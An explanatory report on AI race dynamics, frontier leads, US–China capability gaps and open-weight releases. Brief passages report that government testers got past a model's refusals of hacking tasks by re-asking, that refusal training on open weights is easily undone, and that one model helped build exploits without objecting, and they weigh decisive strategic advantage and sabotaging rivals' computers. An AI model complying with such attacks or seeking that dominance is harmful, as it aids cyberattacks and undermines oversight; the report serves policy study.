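*Racing to the Precipice* and the RAND model both assume that advanced AI arrives at a single moment, which ends the game. In the first, the teams race once and the winner builds an AI that transforms the world. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as "a discontinuous change relative to existing AI", and even in their repeated version the game stops when it appears. Neither model could be used to decide whether Alder or Birch won, since they announced AGI four months apart and under different definitions.

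The size of A − B depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that human-level AI is worth 10 a year for ten years, with no discounting, and that a follower earns the same annual amount once it catches up. Arriving first is then worth 100 and arriving a year later is worth 90, which gives the smaller dividing value of 2. Second place would be worth only 40 if the follower were six years behind, or if the leader had some way to shut it out.

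*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent against a rival that has paused, racing is the better choice only if W is more than 0.525, meaning that the loser gets less than half as much as the winner.

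A − B could be large even if developers approach human-level AI gradually. If AI can do most AI research, a modest lead might grow without anyone crossing a recognisable threshold. A − B might also be negative, because a follower can sometimes copy the leader's successes and avoid its mistakes. In that case, neither country has a reason to accelerate first under the RAND formula.

If human-level AI doesn't arrive at a single moment, the race also has no final round. Rivals that cheat must still deal with each other later, which makes the threat of retaliation stronger. But no safe victory ends the danger, because each advance brings its own risk, so the competitors incur c month after month.

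### Models without a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety knowledge, the firms face a risk λ per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

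In the simplest version λ is constant, and there are two dividing values:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and "pacing", or keeping level with safety, are both equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing values are 0.5 and 1. A firm that slows down gives up growth in its profits. If its rival slows down too, the firm recovers part of that loss, so the lower value contains α − β where the upper one contains α.

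Fudenberg and Koh's model has a coordination game in the middle range, much like RAND's, but no prisoner's dilemma. Where racing is the only outcome, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, though the public may not be better off, since the firms count only their own profits. There is no dilemma because each firm sees the other's moves at once and can respond. RAND's model has no equivalent of the top range, because a country that holds back against an accelerating rival still bears all of c. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader determines the risk, so it can make itself safer by slowing down alone.

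The dilemma returns if firms can hide their best models. When a rival's progress becomes visible only after a delay, a firm can cheat for a while before its rival responds, so in the middle range firms keep pacing only if the delay is short. With the values above, λ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.2 units of time, roughly how long a racing firm would need to raise its profits by half if its rival stood still.

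An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that decide when to stop for good. If each firm learns immediately when the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they learn too slowly, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. Learning faster is not always better, however, because a firm that expects to see its rival stop may wait for the rival to go first.

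These results do not really contradict Armstrong et al., because the two models deal with different kinds of information. A firm that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a firm that can see whether a rival has stopped has a reason to stop as well. An inspection agreement would probably reveal both, so its overall effect is hard to predict from either model alone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also gives the race a finish line, but models progress towards it month by month. Three labs start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to develop more capable models. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to finish, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas labs under a common rule would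 take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the labs' incentive to win until the model reproduced that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The size of the slowdown, by contrast, is a result of the model. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so halving the share spent on capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, delays the finish by only about four months. By the same formula, stretching the race to 69 months requires cutting the share to about 0.06 per cent. The common rule is therefore much closer to a halt than to a slower pace. If only one lab adopts the rule, its rivals slow down only partly.

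### Races with many competitors

*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race as a long series of steps and assumes that successful strategies spread. At each step a team either follows safety precautions or skips them to go faster. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and others copy what their rival did last. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that the teams also share the income from existing AI products in proportion to their speed, so skipping precautions can raise a team's income long before anyone finishes. The risk of disaster increases with the number of times the winner skipped precautions.

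Races with more teams need regulation in more situations, because they are more likely to include a team that never takes precautions, and that team wins even if all the others are careful. If each team independently had a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, 19 per cent of two-team races and 65 per cent of ten-team races would include at least one reckless team.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies another cause. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Gan likewise finds that additional labs make each lab race harder, at least if the additional labs do not increase the industry's total hazard at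 a given research share.

The agreement between these models is some evidence that crowded races are more dangerous, though it may partly reflect similar assumptions about the prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also have the opposite effect. A first-mover advantage encourages firms to deploy too early, but a firm that can learn from its rivals' experiments may wait and let them take the risk.

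### What evidence could test the models

Developers' public statements are poor evidence of which game they are playing. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and take it to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But competitors in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and would say so. They would keep racing even after their rivals stopped, so a developer's behaviour after a competitor visibly slows down would be much better evidence than an interview.

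*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader takes fewer precautions as its nearest rival catches up. Researchers could test this by comparing the gap between competitors with how long each firm tests a model before release, or with how much computing power it uses for safety work. They would need records from inside the firms and would have to account for changes in regulation and in the AI models. For the RAND model, they could roughly estimate A − B from the earnings of firms that arrive second. The effect of cutting safety work on release dates would help them estimate x. Nobody can measure c before a disaster, but developers' beliefs about it might be enough to predict their behaviour.

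Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers to play a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

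The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk did not predict unsafe play either. In analyses they had not planned in advance, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. This fits models in which competitors respond to each other.

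The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just made a safe move, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to an unsafe move, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A new experiment designed to test it would be more convincing.

Language models do not seem to be good substitutes for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading models play the same game, and a version with more than two companies, and found that the models adopted extreme policies while people's choices varied more. This difference matters less if AI systems eventually make such decisions for their developers.

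The experiment with human players also lacked the central feature of the theory, a disaster that harms everyone, including those who were careful. *Racing to the Precipice* and the RAND model both include such a disaster, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A closer test would let one player's unsafe moves wipe out both players' winnings.

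## How large the leads are and whether they last

The results of mathematical race models depend heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader has to cut corners on safety when the gap is small but can be careful when it is large. The gap is easier to measure than enmity or danger, because outsiders can run released AI systems on the same tasks and compare when they came out.

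### How often the lead changes hands

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

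GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Counting Claude 3 Opus, 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some of these changes rest on differences smaller than the margin of error.

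A developer's lead can last longer than its model's time in first place, since the next leading model may come from the same firm. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, lost first place to OpenAI's own o1. A better measure of the lead is how long a different firm took to match the model. The table shows this for three of OpenAI's models, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| OpenAI model | Came out | First match from another firm | Lead |
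|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 84 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |

The lead was about three months in all three cases, though that is a small sample. A later lead lasted only 47 days. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026 with a score of 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then effectively matched it with 161.0.

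### The gap between the United States and China

Every model that has topped the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and looks up when the leading American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Applying the same method to Epoch's later scores gives a gap of about six and a half months at the end of June 2026. The best Chinese model then was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.2, and the leading American model had last been at that level in December 2025.

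The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months.

CAISI treats models as if they were students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

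p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

The two-month and eight-month estimates differ because they come from different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included two tests that are not public. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model was within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material similar to the public tests,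 or the model may be worse at long programming jobs. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

The gap also depends on the subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu AI released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cybersecurity. A month later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tests. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the strongest American models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average.

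Other well-known estimates sound much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed, and Business Today (2026) quotes the report's figure of a 2.7 per cent American lead in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

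A percentage gap like this is a poor measure of how far behind a country is in time. On Epoch's index, Qwen3.7-Max scored only 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but that gap represented more than half a year of progress. If Epoch added 900 to every score, the same lag would appear as a gap of less than 1 per cent. On a test with a maximum score of 100, a leader near the top also has almost no room to pull away. Stanford's report does conflict with Epoch's data on one point. It states that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but on Epoch's index they never did.

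The best-supported estimate of the overall gap in mid-2026 is six to eight months. It is unclear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since then. Bloomberg Intelligence saw it narrowing in October, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could widen to nine months.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these comparisons use only models that developers let others test. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three days after o1 took the lead on Epoch's index, but did not release it until April 2025. In the meantime, Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 144. When o3 came out, it scored 147. Google's brief lead may therefore have been only over the models OpenAI had released, although OpenAI could have improved o3 after announcing it, and Google may also have had a better unreleased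 model.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 38 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, which were both publicly available. Anyone who looked only at public models would have underestimated what American developers could do in this field.

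Published figures probably understate how capable every frontier developer's best models are, but it is harder to guess how this affects the gaps between developers. If American firms test their models for months and Chinese firms release theirs as soon as they are ready, the real gap between the countries is larger than the published one. If both wait equally long, the published gap is about right.

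### How followers catch up

Once a leader publishes a method, or merely shows that a result is possible, followers know what works and can skip the approaches that failed. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge that papers seldom include, such as which promising experiments didn't work.

A more direct way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This spares the follower much of the trial and error that went into the original. However, the follower cannot distill a model that the leader keeps to itself. The leader can also close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or hide the model's reasoning and show only its answers. The Business Times reports that allegations of distillation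 have led US regulators to scrutinize Chinese models more closely and could lead to bans. One cannot tell from the allegations how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

Theft can remove a lead overnight, because a model's trained parameters are a computer file and whoever copies it has the model. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and would not necessarily know how to build the next one.

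Matching an old result also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which had reached almost exactly the same score eight months earlier. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and neither figure includes the failed experiments before the final training run. Even so, a follower with a severe shortage of computing power can apparently still match the leader's earlier results.

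The number of followers also matters. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Between January and May 2026, the best Chinese score on Epoch's index passed from Moonshot to Alibaba, then to Zhipu, then back to Moonshot and Alibaba in turn. An American firm that wants to stay ahead of China has to stay ahead of whichever Chinese developer is doing best, and the failure of any one of them would barely help it.

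None of this shows that followers can take the lead. Most of these advantages disappear once there is nobody left to copy. That may be one reason Chinese models have come within four months of the frontier on Epoch's index but have never passed it.

### What keeps a leader ahead

More computing power lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Those customers bring in money for more chips. They also supply private data that shows the firm where its model fails at real work, which helps it train the next one. Followers with less revenue may struggle to keep up. Bloomberg Intelligence expects that a price war could keep the Chinese AI industry unprofitable until 2030.

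American export controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips. Ahmed counts these controls and a crackdown on distillation among the main threats to Chinese developers.

Still, more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The two models came out a month apart, and GPT-5 scored higher.

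A leader can also keep its best model private and use it only for its own research. This gives up sales but prevents rivals from distilling the model. It could also let the leader use AI to turn a small lead into a very large one.

### When the leader's research speeds up

Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch. If both work at the same speed, Alder will still be three months ahead in a year. But if AI makes Alder's research four times as fast and Birch's speed does not change, Alder will make four years of progress that year, measured at the old pace, while Birch makes one. Alder's lead will grow from three months to 39.

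In general, if L is the initial lead, and a and b are the speeds of the leader and the follower, the gap after t months is

L + (a − b)t.

But Birch may speed up too. If Alder's speed-up comes from its AI, Birch will have an equally good AI three months later and can use it the same way. By then Alder will have made 12 months of progress and Birch three, so the gap will have grown from three months of progress to 12, measured at the old pace. After that both move four times as fast, so Birch reaches each point three months after Alder. The table shows how the gap develops under different assumptions.

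| Alder's speed | Birch's speed | Gap after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Time Birch needs to reach Alder's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 months |
| 1.9 | 1 | about 14 | about 14 months |
| 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 months |
| 4 | 1 for three months, then 4 | 12 | 3 months |
| 1 | 1.5 | Birch is 3 ahead | none, having overtaken Alder after six months |

In the fourth row, Alder's lead in time has not changed, but its system is much further ahead of Birch's at any given moment. The lead in time grows only if something prevents Birch from copying the speed-up, such as a shortage of the chips needed to run thousands of AI researchers. Such a gap in chips seems more likely between an American and a Chinese developer than between two American ones.

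A fourfold speed-up is well beyond what anyone has measured so far. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's higher estimate of 1.9 would be possible if AI also sped up the work that people still led.

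Anthropic would gain nearly 11 months on its rivals every year if it alone were moving 1.9 times as fast, but others are using AI in the same way. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added code representing very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. This suggests that Anthropic is not alone in speeding up, although the data cover a single project and more code does not necessarily mean faster research. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest the same, since three companies came close to a perfect score within about ten weeks.

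How long the acceleration continues depends on whether it can sustain itself. If an AI makes research 10 per cent faster, and the extra research leads to a further gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain levels off at 20 per cent. If each round instead produces at least as large a gain as the last, research keeps accelerating until it runs short of something else, such as chips. A single measurement of the current speed, like METR's, cannot distinguish between these cases. That would take several measurements over time, ideally with computing power held constant, because a firm that keeps buying chips will speed up even if the gains from AI shrink each round.

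### One dominant project or many

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes seriously the possibility that one actor could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other means large enough to let it dominate all others. Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on how long it took to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If it took hours or days, the first project would almost certainly finish before another began. If it took decades, several projects would probably make the transition together. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible.

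If Birch copies Alder's speed-up, the gap in capability is the calendar lead multiplied by the speed-up. A three-month lead at four times the old pace is therefore worth a year of progress at the old pace. On Epoch's index that is about 14 points, the distance between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. It is hard to see how a firm with GPT-5.5 Pro could have stopped everyone who had only o3. At 50 times the old pace, however, the same three-month lead would be worth more than twelve years of progress, longer than large language models have existed.

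Expecting a single winner means assuming either a very large speed-up in AI progress or an obstacle that keeps followers from sharing it. Developers would also need a way to improve AI without spending months training each new version. Otherwise, a leader three months ahead might finish only one new version before its rival caught up with the old one. The leader must also be able to use its advantage before rivals catch up. It might sabotage their computers within days, but buying up the world's chips or persuading governments to shut competitors down would probably take much longer, and both would be hard to hide.

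Those who expect many systems of similar power must assume that ideas and chips remain widely available, that research does not accelerate too abruptly, and that defence can keep up with attack. If defence cannot keep up, even a brief lead could be decisive. The evidence to late 2026 fits their view better than Bostrom's, but it comes from a period when people still directed most AI research, and his argument is about what happens once they no longer do.

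Some people also think that many systems would be safer than one. No single owner or AI would control everyone's future, a mistake in one system could be corrected in the next, and well-behaved systems could help contain a dangerous one. Others argue that more systems mean more chances for one to be dangerous, and that competition puts developers who take precautions at a disadvantage. Much depends on whether a single dangerous system could do irreparable harm before the others stopped it, because having many good ones would not help much if it could.

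Even a lead that never becomes decisive can help safety, because the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. Amodei makes this argument about the United States and China in an essay that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If American developers were seven months ahead and worked at half speed while their Chinese rivals kept going, the lead would last 14 months. It would last longer if the Chinese firms were relying on American advances and therefore slowed down too. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects fear of losing to China to keep the United States from slowing down even if the measured gap grows.

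## What open-weight release does to a lead

A lead gives a developer room to slow down only while its rivals have no comparable model. An open-weight release can give all of them one at the same time. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, a competitor that was two years behind can download them and run the same model within days.

Suppose Alder reaches a dangerous threshold at the start of January, such as AI that can do most AI research, and Birch reaches it in April. A third firm, Cedar, gets there at the start of May and publishes its model's weights. Every company, government and criminal group with enough chips then has AI past the threshold, including many that could never have trained such a model. If Alder and Birch had agreed to a six-month pause from January, inspectors would spend its last two months examining dangerous capabilities that were already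 available in a model anyone could download. Alder would still have its chips and staff, but would no longer have any say over who uses AI of that kind.

### What a release gives away

Open weights differ from full open source and from published research in what they let other people do.

| What the developer publishes | What others can do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| a research paper | repeat the method | data, code and a costly training run |
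| the weights | run the model and adapt it | chips to run it on |
| the weights, code and training data | also study how the developer made the model, and rebuild it | chips for a full training run |

Open weights do not necessarily come with the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. A licence may add legal limits, which matter to a company with lawyers but are unlikely to stop a criminal or a foreign army.

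Publication is also permanent. A developer can take down its own copy, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that this would have no practical effect because other copies would remain online.

A developer that releases its model's weights also loses most of its safeguards. A firm that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and fix weaknesses as they appear. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that these safeguards depend on controlling access to the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks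 without undoing its training, by asking again until it agreed. According to The Decoder, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop software exploits without objecting.

### How long the delay is

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months. They took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and applied Epoch's method for comparing American and Chinese models, but with a different test of when two models are level. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. To measure the lag, they counted an open model as level with a former leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of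 7 to 11.

The test is lenient. If Edwards and Emberson had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November, when it took the lead from GPT-5 (150) with about 153.5, so under the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. Its lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out or the comparison ended. The lenient test probably also explains why the four-month lag is shorter than Epoch's gap of six to seven months between American and Chinese models, since the best open models in this period were Chinese.

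Epoch warns that even its figures may be too low, because of the same problems with public tests and unreleased models that affect comparisons between countries.

AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skills. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so this gap has narrowed.

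AISI warns against extending these results to other abilities. It also says they do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The delay varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The delay has also varied over time. Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, whereas DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, though it did not fully catch up.

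By late 2026 the leading open-weight models included Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM series, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 and Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo 177 days.

Ordinary users may hardly notice such a lag. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the votes from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Kimi K3 at 1,488 points in late November and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,527. That 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. In web development, where Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 139 points, the figure is about 69 per cent. A company with a closed leading model may therefore find it hard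 to charge much more for conversation, but keep a more valuable advantage in difficult technical work.

### Who can run the models

Anyone can download the weights, but running a large model takes a lot of memory. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. One with two trillion needs about 1,000 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next word may use different parameters.

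People without such machines can rent time on someone else's. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for either of the Claude models. A single user can easily afford that. Speeding up AI research might cost far more, since it could take thousands of copies running continuously, as well as chips for their experiments.

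An open-weight release gives everyone the same software, but how much they can do with it still depends on their hardware. A small firm gets a cheap and capable assistant. If Cedar's model can do most AI research, Alder should worry most about a rival with a huge data centre and mediocre researchers, because the model provides the research skill that rival lacked. The need for hardware also leaves governments some control, because they can still regulate chips and cloud companies after losing control of the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

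### Bostrom on openness and the race

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* set out the strategic problem in 2017, when most leading AI companies still published much of their work. It mainly discusses the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom expects openness to spread existing techniques faster, which he thinks is good in the near term, but he worries about the final stage of a race to superintelligence.

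If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. The leader then cannot pause without giving up its lead. In Bostrom's example, a team has a working AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If the team does that work, a less careful competitor may overtake it. By Epoch's estimate, an open model would match the team's own in about four months. Bostrom adds that the leader also could not stay ahead if a safety measure made its AI much slower. He expects a larger field to be more dangerous, and most of the later mathematical models of crowded races give the same result.

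His argument applies less directly to weights. Followers who download a model, like a thief who copies the file, may not learn how to build a better one. But they avoid the training run, which they would still need if they had only published algorithms. If the model can do AI research, the distinction largely disappears, because the model can help them work out how to build its successor.

Bostrom also describes the opposite effect. Developers who believe they will share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. Openness today could help by committing developers to share later, but a firm that can stop publishing at any time has made no such commitment. Bostrom recognises that the safest policy for the race might be to publish early and stop near the end, but everyone would then know that the sharing was temporary.

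Overall, he tentatively concludes that openness about code and science probably makes the race more dangerous in its last stages. He is much more favourable to openness about safety methods, goals and plans, which a developer can share while keeping its weights private.

### The case for release

Many supporters of open release mainly fear concentrated power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people justifiably feared leaving the creation of AGI, and the choice of its values, to a few. Elon Musk, then a backer of OpenAI, had argued a year earlier that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future, but he objects that some technologies may make attack much easier than defence, and then every additional owner increases the chance that somebody will use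 them. Musk's supporters can reply that a single owner might be the attacker, and nobody would be strong enough to resist. Much depends on whether a single user could do irreparable harm, as it does in the dispute over whether one dominant project is better than many.

Supporters of open release also value outside scrutiny. In an open letter in the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies argued that a worldwide community of researchers can examine open models, find their weaknesses and build safeguards (The News, *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*). Bostrom's reason for involving outsiders is that developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback. But a developer could let chosen researchers study the weights privately, and if the public finds a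 flaw in an open model, nobody can repair all the copies. Supporters can reply that researchers chosen by a firm depend on its goodwill, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. An independent body with a legal right of access would address both sides' concerns better than publishing the weights does.

In cybersecurity, a hospital or power company can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model later. Attackers get the same model and can strip out its safeguards. Defenders may still have a head start. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which people with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses. This is an argument for delaying release, and the delay helps only organisations that can fix their systems within four to seven months.

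Open-weight models appeal to poorer countries because the models themselves are free and no foreign company or government can switch them off. In early June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not easily screen its users and took both models offline, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. A business in India that had downloaded a Chinese model would have kept its access. A country without enough chips must rent them, often from abroad, so it still depends on foreign suppliers. But it can choose among many hosts for an open model, and smaller models need only modest machines. It would also still depend on someone else to publish the next version.

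### Why followers publish

Giving away a model that is expensive to develop makes sense for a firm that earns its money elsewhere. Bostrom compares such a firm to a mining company that invents a better way to extract ore and profits from using it in its own mines, even if others copy the method. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services. A free model also puts pressure on the leader's prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says many of the letter's backers want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

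A firm has less reason to publish a model's weights once it has a leading model to sell. OpenAI made openness part of its identity at its founding, but its best models are now closed. In August 2025 it released a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 141 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scored 150.

Meta has also become less open with its models. It published its Llama models for years, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that it could do so because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own interface. That summer it still signed the open letter defending the right to publish models.

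Chinese developers have stronger reasons to release their weights. Many foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to China, but a downloaded model sends nothing back. Open release also suits developers who lack the chips to serve users worldwide themselves. By June 2026, according to Dawn, DeepSeek had the largest share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen from 55 to 33 per cent since January. The American order of early June came too late to explain most of that fall, so low prices are a likelier cause.

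Even so, Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time in the spring of 2026. Transpacifica attributes this to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu continued to publish theirs.

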